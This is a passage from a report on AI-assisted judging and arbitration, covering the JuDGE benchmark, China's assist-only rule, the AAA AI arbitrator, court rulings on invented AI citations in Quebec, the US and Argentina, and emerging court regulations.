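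Outside researchers also need published judgments to study. Yicai reports that Chinese courts put 19.2 million online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025. Liu recommends publishing all of them.

### How well models write Chinese criminal judgments

*JuDGE* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures some of the content of drafted judgments. Models received the facts section of a real criminal judgment and wrote the complete document, including the charge, the sentence and the fine, so unlike the Shenzhen system, they had to reach the result themselves. The dataset contains 2,505 cases, 501 for testing and the rest for training.

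The benchmark compares each draft with the real judgment in four ways:

- **Penalties.** The score for a prison term or fine is 1 − |predicted − actual| / (the larger of the two), which is the same as dividing the smaller figure by the larger. If the court imposed 14 months and the draft says 20, the score is 14/20, or 0.70.
- **Charges.** The F1 score combines the share of the real charges that the draft includes with the share of its charges that are real. A perfect score is 1.
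- **Statutes.** The same F1 score applies to the articles of criminal law that the draft cites.
- **Similarity.** Two automatic measures compare the meaning of the draft's reasons and result with the original's. The table uses one of them, BERTScore, for the reasons.

| Model and method | Prison term | Fine | Charges | Statutes | Similarity of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
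| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on judgments | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained, with retrieval | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LexiLaw 6B, no extra training | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

These models are small and well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current system could do, though the pattern is still useful. The best drafts nearly always had the right charge, but the shorter of the drafted and actual prison terms was on average only about two thirds of the longer. Training on real judgments improved the drafts' choice of statutes much more than their sentencing.

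LexiLaw, a model built for legal work, scored 0.73 for the similarity of its reasons to a court's but cited almost none of the right statutes. Its citation score was low partly because the benchmark gives zero for any item it can't find in a badly formatted document. Even so, a judge should not take reasons that resemble a court's as a sign that the law in them is correct.

Su and colleagues also tested how well software can find the relevant statutes. Their best search tool, which they had trained for this task, included 83 percent of the articles cited in the real judgment among its first ten results. A judge who received only those ten would be missing about one article in six. The Shenzhen system may do better, but its protection against invented statutes does not prevent it from omitting relevant ones.

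The benchmark treats the original judge's decision as the correct answer. Two law students reviewed each document, including its reasoning and sentence, and Su and colleagues dropped any document on which the two disagreed. This makes the answers more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hard cases. Judges also have some discretion in sentencing, so a second judge who read the same facts wouldn't score a perfect 1 either. The scores for prison terms are difficult to interpret without knowing what a second judge would score.

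The dataset is also limited because the court wrote the facts after deciding which evidence to believe. Researchers could still use it for the missing test of the Shenzhen system by giving a model the facts with a wrong charge and recording whether it wrote the judgment anyway.

### The rule that AI may only assist

The Supreme People's Court set the governing rule in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under this rule, as Yicai quotes it, AI may not replace judges' decisions, however advanced the technology becomes, and its output may serve only as a reference. Judges must make the ruling and take responsibility for it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role. A separate opinion on judicial responsibility gives judges lifelong responsibility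 for the quality of their cases.

The Shenzhen procedure follows this rule closely, since the judge decides the case before the model drafts the judgment, and the judge then revises the draft. Lifelong responsibility also gives her a strong reason to read it carefully. But the rule assigns responsibility for mistakes without providing a way to find them. The judge in Lin's case would comply fully by reading the draft, agreeing with every sentence and signing it.

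The rule also allows courts to use AI output as a reference for supervising judges. This matters because some Chinese systems put pressure on the judge's decision, whereas the drafting function in Shenzhen takes the decision as given.

### Warnings when a ruling departs from similar cases

Chinese courts have long promoted "similar judgments for similar cases", a policy that China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) describes as a way to supervise trials. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes software that supports this policy. A judge uploads a complaint or hearing record, and the system finds comparable cases, suggests an outcome and calculates the expected sentence.

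FaXin, a national legal model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, goes further. Ferrari and colleagues, relying on a manuscript by Lim and Akdemir, report that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from the AI's recommendation. It also time-stamps each action and links it to the judge's performance review. The parties see the final judgment but not the data or the algorithm that influenced it. A judge whose career depends partly on these records may treat the recommendation as more than a reference, despite the rule.

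There is a good argument for some kind of warning. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, Wu Yuhao (吴雨豪, 2021) analyzed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that the judge's identity explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did, but a few departed significantly from that practice, some of them for several types of crime. Wu proposes respecting the discretion of the majority and correcting the outliers. A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets, and comparing judges like this is a sensible way to choose cases for review.

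Equal treatment is a legal aim, so consistency has some value even apart from accuracy. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) argues that Chinese courts understand "reliability" as a property of the whole system, which central oversight protects, while common law courts understand it as accuracy in the individual case, which the parties test by challenging each other. A warning system can therefore be reliable in the Chinese sense without being reliable in the common law sense.

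However, agreement with past rulings is only a proxy for correctness. It carries over old mistakes and outdated law, and it fails when a new case differs in a way the software doesn't recognize. Suppose landlords won 80 of 100 earlier deposit disputes because most tenants had no evidence. A judge who finds Zhao's message and rules for Lin would be correct, but her ruling would depart from the pattern and could trigger an alert.

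Warnings can also make the pattern stronger over time, because, as Ferrari and colleagues point out, decisions influenced by AI later become training data. Suppose 30 percent of rulings depart from the usual result and judges withdraw half of those departures after a warning, leaving 15 percent. If the system were then retrained only on the new rulings, another round of warnings would leave 7.5 percent. Real training data change more slowly because they also include older cases, but the drift would be in the same direction. The growing agreement could look like evidence that the law was settled, even though the law had not changed. Fan Chuanming (樊传明, 2025), in *被敞视的法官*, similarly warns that constant digital supervision can make rulings uniform only in form, and argues that reform should return its focus to judges' substantive work of deciding cases.

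A drafting tool and a warning tool used together would still miss one kind of mistake. If the judge in Lin's case overlooks the message and rules for Zhao, the model drafts the reasons for her ruling, and the warning tool gives no alert because landlords usually win.

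## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit founded in 1926 to settle disputes outside court, has built an AI system that proposes the result of a case as well as writing the reasons. In Shenzhen, by contrast, the judge chooses the result before the model writes the reasons.

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. The parties agree, often in their original contract, to let an arbitrator decide their dispute. Courts will enforce her decision, called an award, much as they would a judgment. She must normally apply the contract and the law that governs it, so a system that drafts her award has a legal objective, as a court's system does.

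### From filing to award

The association opened the system on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), presents this as a deliberately narrow start. The system now also takes two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Both sides have to opt in, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

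The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system's main web page, describes the process:

1. Each side submits a position statement, its evidence and its legal authorities.
2. The system summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system writes an overview of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
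4. The system summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyzes each issue, and she can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The system drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator revises, finalizes and issues.

The American Arbitration Association has described its AI arbitrator's role in different ways. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, says the system "applies law, and drafts a proposed award". The association's current page calls it mainly an analytical and summarizing tool and stresses that a human always decides. Both can be accurate, but the system is proposing an outcome when it drafts an award that says who wins and how much.

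The arbitrator also reads the system's analysis before she writes her own reasons. That could alert her to a point she would have missed, or lead her to accept a mistake she would not have made herself. She can probably think most independently when she edits the list of issues, because the system has not yet analyzed them.

### Past awards as a specification

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the American Arbitration Association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association then refined it with examples labeled by experts. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* says the system uses structured prompts to produce the draft. According to the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, as the Shenzhen system does.

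The past awards show how arbitrators have decided, which may differ from what the contract and the law required. Suppose a storm ruins a half-finished roof and the repair costs $80,000. Under the contract, the roofer bears any loss until the owner accepts the work. Both sides agree that the owner had not accepted it, so the owner owes nothing, but the roofer claims the $80,000 anyway. If past arbitrators tended to split such losses, perhaps because it seemed fair, a system that had learned to do the same would propose $40,000.

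Testing the system against past awards could make this worse. Suppose that arbitrators in 100 earlier disputes over the same kind of clause split the loss in 60 and applied the clause in 40. A system that always split the loss would match 60 percent of the awards, and one that always applied the clause would match 40 percent. Developers who chose the system that matched more past awards would pick the first, even though the clause should have been applied in all 100 disputes.

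Nobody outside the association can easily tell whether the 1,500 awards contain habits like this. Best Lawyers raises the questions of which cases the association used and who won them. Awards may also contain more uncorrected legal errors than court judgments, because a losing party can rarely appeal an award.

The rest of the specification could correct a tendency to split losses. An expert could label a split award as wrong, or an instruction could require the system to begin with the clause that allocates the loss. A tester could check whether the correction worked by running the roof dispute twice and changing only the clause, so that the owner bears the loss in the second version. The correct awards are $0 and $80,000, but a system that still splits losses would propose $40,000 both times. The car-accident experiment used the same method, changing the governing law but not the injuries.

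Outsiders may be able to run a version of this test. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same analytical reasoning to produce a nonbinding outcome from one party's submission. A lawyer could also use the simulator to try several versions of a brief and file the most successful one. This could favor parties who can afford more attempts, since Suttle and Lillis found that every model they tested could be persuaded to some extent.

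Quinn Emanuel also notes that reasoning from past outcomes makes results more predictable and consistent. Businesses value predictability, and a roofer who knows that arbitrators split storm losses can adjust his price. But the owner in this example had already bargained for a clause that put the whole loss on the roofer, and a predictable error would still deprive him of that protection.

### What the parties can and can't correct

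In ordinary arbitration, the parties may not learn how the arbitrator understood their papers until the award arrives. The AI arbitrator's summaries let them check this earlier, and Quinn Emanuel suggests the process may be more transparent than a typical arbitration. That seems right for the facts. If the summary says the owner accepted the roof before the storm, or gives the cost as $8,000, one side has a strong reason to object. The tenant in the Shenzhen example would have had the chance to point out that the summary omitted her landlord's promise.

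But the parties check only whether the summary matches what they submitted. If the owner falsely states that the roofer left the site unprotected, an accurate summary will repeat the false statement. The roofer can dispute it, but somebody still has to decide whom to believe.

Legal errors are harder for the parties to catch. Both parties could approve a summary that quotes the clause about storm losses correctly, and the system could still wrongly propose to split the loss. That mistake would appear in the analysis of the issues or in the draft award, but the association shows the parties neither document. They see only the final award, when it is too late to comment.

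The association could show both sides the analysis before the arbitrator finalizes the award. The owner's lawyer could then point out in a paragraph that the clause puts the whole loss on the roofer. Each side would probably contest every unfavorable point, which would use up some of the time the system saves, but the parties could check for a misapplied clause before it affects the award.

The human arbitrator currently has to catch these errors, and the October 2025 page says she is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies". She has the whole file and special training, so she is better placed to do this than the Utah judges who set bail from a few short documents. The association could test whether arbitrators notice a misapplied clause in a well-written draft by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many arbitrators correct them. The Catala researchers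 did something similar when they planted a bug for law students to find.

### Advertised savings and the missing track record

The association advertises resolution times 20 to 25 percent shorter and costs 35 to 45 percent lower. Its October 2025 page gave the same time saving and a cost saving of 35 percent or more, and attributed both to early testing. Its article *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports savings of about 20 percent in time and 35 percent in cost during pilot testing. The figures therefore originated in trials before the launch, not in customers' disputes on the live system.

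Those disputes were slow to arrive. According to Quinn Emanuel, the system had produced no awards by March 2026, the latest count available. One reason is that both parties must consent, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. Contracts signed before the launch would not have mentioned the system, and a party who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

The launch announcement says that starting with a narrow set of cases allowed the association to test the system's accuracy, but it gives no results, and the main web page gives no accuracy figure. The tests may have been careful, but a customer would need to know what counted as a correct answer, since a test against past awards could favor a system that splits losses. A short record of real awards would not establish the system's accuracy, because even 30 awards without an error would be compatible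 with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent.

The cost savings could also come partly from less human review. In a case without witnesses, much of the cost is presumably the arbitrator's time. The parties lose nothing if she saves hours by not having to summarize invoices, but they get less review if she saves them by not working out for herself who should win.

### Why a legal error may never come to light

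If the arbitrator signs the $40,000 award, the owner probably can't get it overturned. The Federal Arbitration Act lets US courts set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias, serious procedural misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the law. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and a tenant had agreed that a court could overturn their award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The US Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds are exclusive, so the parties could not add to them by contract.

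Some courts will still set aside an award if the arbitrator knew the law and deliberately ignored it, but this does not cover an arbitrator who overlooks a misapplied clause in a draft. Parties can agree to a private appeal before other arbitrators, though this would reduce the savings that attracted them to the system.

Courts limit their review of arbitration awards so that arbitration doesn't become the first stage of a lawsuit, and human arbitrators' mistakes went uncorrected long before AI. But a single AI system could repeat the same mistake in many disputes. Awards are usually private, so an owner who loses $40,000 may never learn that other owners with the same clause lost in the same way.

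The association is in the best position to notice, because it has access to the drafts and the final awards. It could publish how often arbitrators change the proposed winner or amount, and let independent experts review an anonymous sample. A low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators aren't reading them closely. The test with planted errors would help distinguish between the two.

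### The Quebec award with invented authorities

In April 2026, a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The arbitrator had no connection with the association's system. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The case was *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in the Quebec Superior Court. A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for 23 months when it said it had beds available but received no payment. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Their agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but the home's association did not send one until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot,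 dismissed the claim as too late.

The care home and its association first argued that the award was wrong in law, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to change the three-year period for bringing such a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an error of law is not a ground for setting aside an award in Quebec, even when the law is a matter of public policy, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. He also noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract, so Jeanniot's conclusion was at least defensible.

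Their argument about procedure succeeded. Quebec law allows a court to set aside an award if the arbitrator did not follow the procedure that the parties had agreed on. Sheehan required the violation to be significant and to call the integrity of the process into question. He then weighed the nature of the violation, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and its effect on the award.

Using AI was not in itself a violation, and Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks. But the parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten, and they were entitled to his decision. Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because a person who tries to justify a first impression sometimes discovers that it was wrong. Liu raised the same concern about judges in Shenzhen who leave the writing of reasons to a model.

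The award's citations were the proof that Jeanniot had relied on AI. In his own reasoning, he cited one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award. The article could not be found, and none of the decisions existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority objected that only an expert could show that AI had been used, but Sheehan only had to find it more likely than not. Since every source behind the reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. A proper search might have led Jeanniot to reconsider, so the violation had probably affected the outcome. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

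The invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence that software chose the result, because Jeanniot could have made up his mind at the hearing and then had a model write the reasons. Sheehan's reasoning suggests that having a model write them would also have been a serious violation. He added that an award could survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue, and that a court able to review questions of law might uphold a correct decision despite the violation.

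Quebec's test would apply differently to the association's system. Parties who opt in have agreed to let AI draft the award, so the drafting alone would not depart from the procedure they chose. But they were also promised that a human arbitrator would make the decision, and an arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would break that promise.

Proving this would be difficult. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without invented citations to reveal it. Retrieval makes such citations less likely, so the $40,000 award could quote the real contract and cite real cases even if the arbitrator relied too heavily on the draft. The owner's best evidence might be a record of how long she spent on the draft and what she changed, if the association keeps one and a court orders its release.

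## Faulty AI-assisted rulings and the rules courts have made

Like the Quebec arbitrator, two US federal judges signed text that nobody had properly checked, although both required several rounds of review. In July 2025, they withdrew the error-filled orders, which their staff had prepared with AI. Most courts' main safeguard is human review, in which a judge checks the AI's output, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. The faulty rulings give some evidence of whether this checking happens and what it misses.

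### The orders by Judges Neals and Wingate

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) describes how he misused real cases. He quoted *Dang v. Amarin* as calling executives' behavior "classic evidence of scienter" (intent to deceive), a phrase that does not appear in that decision. He also attributed a second quotation to a case that does not contain it and identified a New Jersey case as a New York one. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* adds that he misstated the outcomes of cases and attributed invented quotations to the defendants.

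In July, lawyers in a separate case complained of "pervasive and material inaccuracies" in the opinion. On July 22, CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, listed errors in a letter to the court, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

Neals (2025) later explained, in answer to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals had banned this, but only orally. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but an early draft went onto the public docket without that review.

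Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. It also cited a case that does not exist, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Both sides noticed errors, Magnolia Tribune reports. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

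Wingate (2025) gave Grassley a similar explanation. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case, and an early draft had gone out without the final review. Wingate described the errors as failures to confirm information, not mistakes in "core legal reasoning". That seems too generous for the errors about the state law, because a judge deciding whether to block a law needs its exact wording.

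Both judges blamed a skipped review. If they are right, the incidents show that chambers do not always follow their own review policies, but not how many errors a completed review would have caught. The errors were caught by lawyers who knew the cases and had good reason to read every line. Some, such as errors about who the parties were, were easy to spot. Fewer people would have noticed a draft that misapplied a real case, and those who did might have taken it for an ordinary legal mistake. Obvious errors are therefore probably overrepresented among the incidents that become public.

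Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review policy. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Attaching the cases seems a better remedy than a written ban, because the intern had already broken Neals's oral ban and Wingate can easily check whether the printouts are there.

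Judges delegated drafts long before AI. In the ABA Journal article *Who or what is to blame*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said that most judges tell their clerks how they want to rule and ask them for a first draft, but that she had never heard of a clerk making up a case name or a quotation. A judge could therefore assume that the cases in a clerk's draft were real and concentrate on the reasoning. That assumption is unsafe for a draft written with AI, so a judge who reviews one in the usual way may miss invented cases and quotations.

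### What a database lookup catches

Citing an invented case is a failure of adherence because a judge must decide according to the law, and an invented case is not part of it. The result can still be correct, since real cases might support the same rule. Above the Law did not identify any conclusion of law in the CorMedix opinion as necessarily wrong. But when the cited authority is fictitious, the opinion gives readers no reason to think the result is correct, and they have to redo the research to find out.

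Invented quotations can do similar damage. If an earlier court had called such behavior "classic evidence" of intent to deceive, its ruling would strongly favor the shareholders, but a real case that only discusses intent to deceive may help them much less.

Looking up a citation in a legal database catches some of these errors and misses others:

| Error | Example | Does a lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
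| The case does not exist | The case in Wingate's order | Yes |
| Real case, wrong court | The New Jersey case in Neals's opinion | Yes, if someone compares the details |
| Real case, invented quotation | *Dang v. Amarin* | Only with a search of the full text |
| Real case, misstated outcome | Several in Neals's opinion | No, someone has to read the case |
| People who are not in the case file | Four people in Wingate's order | No, someone has to read the file |

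The hardest citation error to catch is a real case cited for something it does not hold, because the name, court and date are all correct. Even the printouts in Wingate's new procedure help only if someone reads them to check that they support the claim.

Asking a chatbot whether a cited case exists is less reliable than looking the case up. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case from January 2025. Only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed, and the applicants had cited one of those incorrectly. Judge Bezuidenhout entered one of the nonexistent cases into ChatGPT, which falsely confirmed that it existed and was relevant. A current chatbot that searches a legal database would probably do better, but a clerk would still have to open the case to be sure.

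Specialized research tools search real databases, but they can still misuse the cases they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. Depending on the product, 17 to 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They ran the tests in 2024, so today's products probably make fewer mistakes. Still, a judge who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed many of these errors.

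### The Chubut conviction, annulled and then restored

An appeals court in Argentina annulled a conviction over the use of AI, though it found no invented legal authorities. On June 4, 2025, Judge Carlos Richeri sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbing a home in Esquel, a town in Chubut province. Payalef's lawyer appealed and challenged the two main pieces of evidence, which were footage from cameras near the home and an expert's comparison of that footage with Payalef and his car. Among other things, he objected that the expert's report was dated five days after the examination date given to the defense.

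In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A.* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel found a leftover line from a chatbot just above the part of the ruling that rejected these objections. The line introduced a new version of the section as "ready to copy and paste". The judges annulled the ruling on their own initiative and ordered a new trial.

Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the lead opinion, had several reasons. Richeri had not disclosed that he used AI, so nobody knew which tool he used or what he asked it to do. Neither the parties nor the appeals court could therefore trace his reasoning. The section contained people's names, which suggested that he had given the chatbot confidential details. He had also left the stray line in, so he could hardly have checked the text properly. Estefanía thought he had probably delegated the decision itself. She admitted that without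 the line, the court would never have discovered that he used AI.

On March 13, 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under Chubut's criminal procedure code, a court can annul a ruling only for substantial harm to a constitutional guarantee or concrete prejudice to a party. The province's AI guidelines bind judges, but breaking them is not enough by itself to annul a ruling. The highest court held that a judge must give reasons that others can check, but his deliberations are secret and he need not list the tools he used. It sent the case to a new panel of appeal judges to decide the defense's original objections.

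*The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (La Nación, 2025) reported that Richeri would face an investigation. He was still convicting defendants in September 2026, according to *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026).

The highest court's approach is reasonable for errors that are visible in the text. The new panel can decide for itself whether the expert's report was valid evidence, whoever wrote the section about it. But Estefanía also questioned whether Richeri made the decision, and the approach does not resolve that. Good reasons in a ruling are weak evidence that he weighed the objections himself, since a model could have written those reasons too.

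The ruling seems to conflict with the Quebec decision to set aside an arbitration award, which treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. Some of the difference probably comes from what each court could review. The Quebec court could not correct an arbitrator's ordinary legal errors, so it could review little besides the procedure. In Chubut, the appeals court can reexamine the evidence and the law, so how Richeri wrote his ruling matters less.

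### The lawsuit against a Nevada judge

A party who suspects that a judge left the decision to AI might try to sue the judge, as T. Matthew Phillips did in Nevada. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that Judge Mari Parlade denied five motions in Phillips's divorce case as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips insisted that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He argued that Parlade would have noticed it if she had looked at the motions herself, so she must have relied entirely on AI. This was weak evidence, since a person in a hurry could make the same mistake.

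On August 12, 2026, a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit *Phillips v. Parlade* because US judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI was not a judicial act. The court answered that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that he had cited no authority for treating an AI-made ruling differently (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*).

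The court never decided whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she did. The court also did not approve of delegating decisions to AI. Judicial immunity exists so that losing parties appeal instead of suing the judge. But it also means that even when courts call judges fully responsible for AI output, the people those judges harm usually cannot get damages from them. Higher courts can still reverse the judges' rulings, and disciplinary bodies can punish them.

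### What the rules require courts to show

When Neals and Wingate issued their orders, US federal courts had no national guidance on how judges should use AI. Interim guidance followed on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify all output and states that they are accountable. It leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Judges therefore have to show very little about how they use AI, and the recommendation to verify resembles the policies Neals and Wingate already had.

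The judges of England and Wales went further on October 9, 2026, when they published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promising "strict safeguards and robust testing". Scottish Legal News' *England* summarizes the rules. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, and the responsible judge must verify and approve any AI-generated material. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who once put a paragraph from ChatGPT in a judgment, chairs a steering group that must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

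The English statement comes close to requiring measured accuracy. Pilot projects have assessed how reliable the tools' outputs are and how much human checking they need, which are the right things to measure. But Scottish Legal News reports no results from the pilots and no minimum score for the tools. The first version of the judiciary's separate AI guidance, from December 2023, did not generally require judges to describe the research behind a judgment. Chubut's highest court took the same view of Richeri's tools.

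India's proposed rules are more detailed. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* counts 57 regulations in the draft that the Supreme Court of India released on June 3, 2026. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable. According to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, the draft allows AI for research, drafting and translation but bars it from deciding cases or predicting bail outcomes. That wording leaves unclear whether the ban would cover the risk scores that US courts use, which predict defendants' behavior rather than bail outcomes.

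The Indian draft also requires lawyers to tell the court when they use AI to prepare pleadings or evidence. When a court uses AI to transcribe a hearing, a designated officer must review the transcript and certify that it is accurate. The certificate shows that someone took responsibility for one transcript, but not how often the software makes mistakes or how many of them the officer misses.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires the most evidence, and it puts much of the burden on the company that supplies the system. Annex III, point 8, classifies a system as high-risk if its supplier intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. The supplier of a high-risk system must test it before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article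 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions. The system must log its operation automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system and helps them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Courts that use such a system in decisions about people must tell those people they are using it.

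These duties would have given Estefanía some of what she wanted in Chubut, namely disclosure and a record. But the EU rules also have gaps. The Act does not define a correct legal answer, so a supplier might measure accuracy as agreement with past rulings, including their mistakes. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from the high-risk category. The supplier of a tool that summarizes case files might claim this exemption, although a summary that leaves out one message can change the result. The category also depends on the supplier's intended use, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that an intern uses without permission, which is how the CorMedix errors began.

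European courts also have little or no experience with these duties. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### Responsibility and detection

There is a good case for making a human judge responsible for AI-assisted rulings. A losing party needs someone to appeal against, and higher courts need reasons that someone stands behind. Because a senator could demand an explanation from Judges Neals and Wingate, outsiders know which tools their staff used and which checks they skipped. A judge who expects such questions also has a reason to read carefully.

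Disclosure can make that responsibility more useful. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, another South African case that Mawson describes, a borrower claimed that his bank had not counted some of his payments. The judge disclosed that ChatGPT had matched the payments to the bank's ledger and that the judge had then checked the result. The borrower could compare the same figures himself, but he would find it much harder to check whether a chatbot had influenced the judge's view of a witness.

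Critics can still object that making judges responsible for AI errors does not ensure that they will find them. A judge may read more attentively, but she still has to work out which sentence is wrong. The same objection applies to the Chinese rule that AI may only assist.

Appeals do not reliably catch these errors. On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court of India condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog. One was the appellate tribunal, whose job is to correct the other's mistakes. The error came to light only in the Supreme Court, which many litigants cannot afford to reach.

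Judges seem to review AI drafts best when they already know the case. In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes asking a tool based on the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to draft findings in a Texas voting-rights case he had already decided. He could tell that only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant and that it discussed parties who had left the case. The tool applied the same legal standard as he had, but he suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favored that standard, had filed more briefs. A judge who saw only that the standard was correct would have had no reason to suspect a problem. He warns that judges can become "anchored" to an AI's answer but doesn't measure how often this happens.

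*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured automation bias in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Reviewing a judgment is a different task from reading a mammogram, and judges may be more skeptical. But the radiologists could check the image themselves, much as a judge can check the case file, and wrong suggestions still misled many of them.

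Studies in law have found similar results. Most of the law students who certified a piece of tax code had missed its planted bug, and most bail judges in one study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Neither group reviewed AI-drafted judgments, and no published study appears to measure how many planted legal errors judges catch in such drafts.

The number of drafts makes this more urgent. In the first half of 2026, administrative courts in the Argentine province of Río Negro used AI to help write 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings, or 79 percent, according to BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). Judges remain responsible for every decision. But if 5 percent of those drafts contained a serious error and the judges caught 80 percent of the faulty ones, they would still have signed about 35 faulty rulings.

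Better software would help less if it made judges less careful. If the share of faulty drafts fell to 1 percent, a judge would see so few errors that she might stop looking closely. If she and her colleagues then caught only 20 percent of the faulty drafts, they would still sign about 28 faulty rulings. That would be only a fifth fewer than before, even though faulty drafts had become five times rarer.

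These percentages are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for Río Negro or, it seems, for any other court. The English pilots may have produced similar figures when they assessed how much human checking each tool needs. If the judiciary published those results, including how many errors the reviewers missed, other courts could judge how much protection a judge's signature provides.
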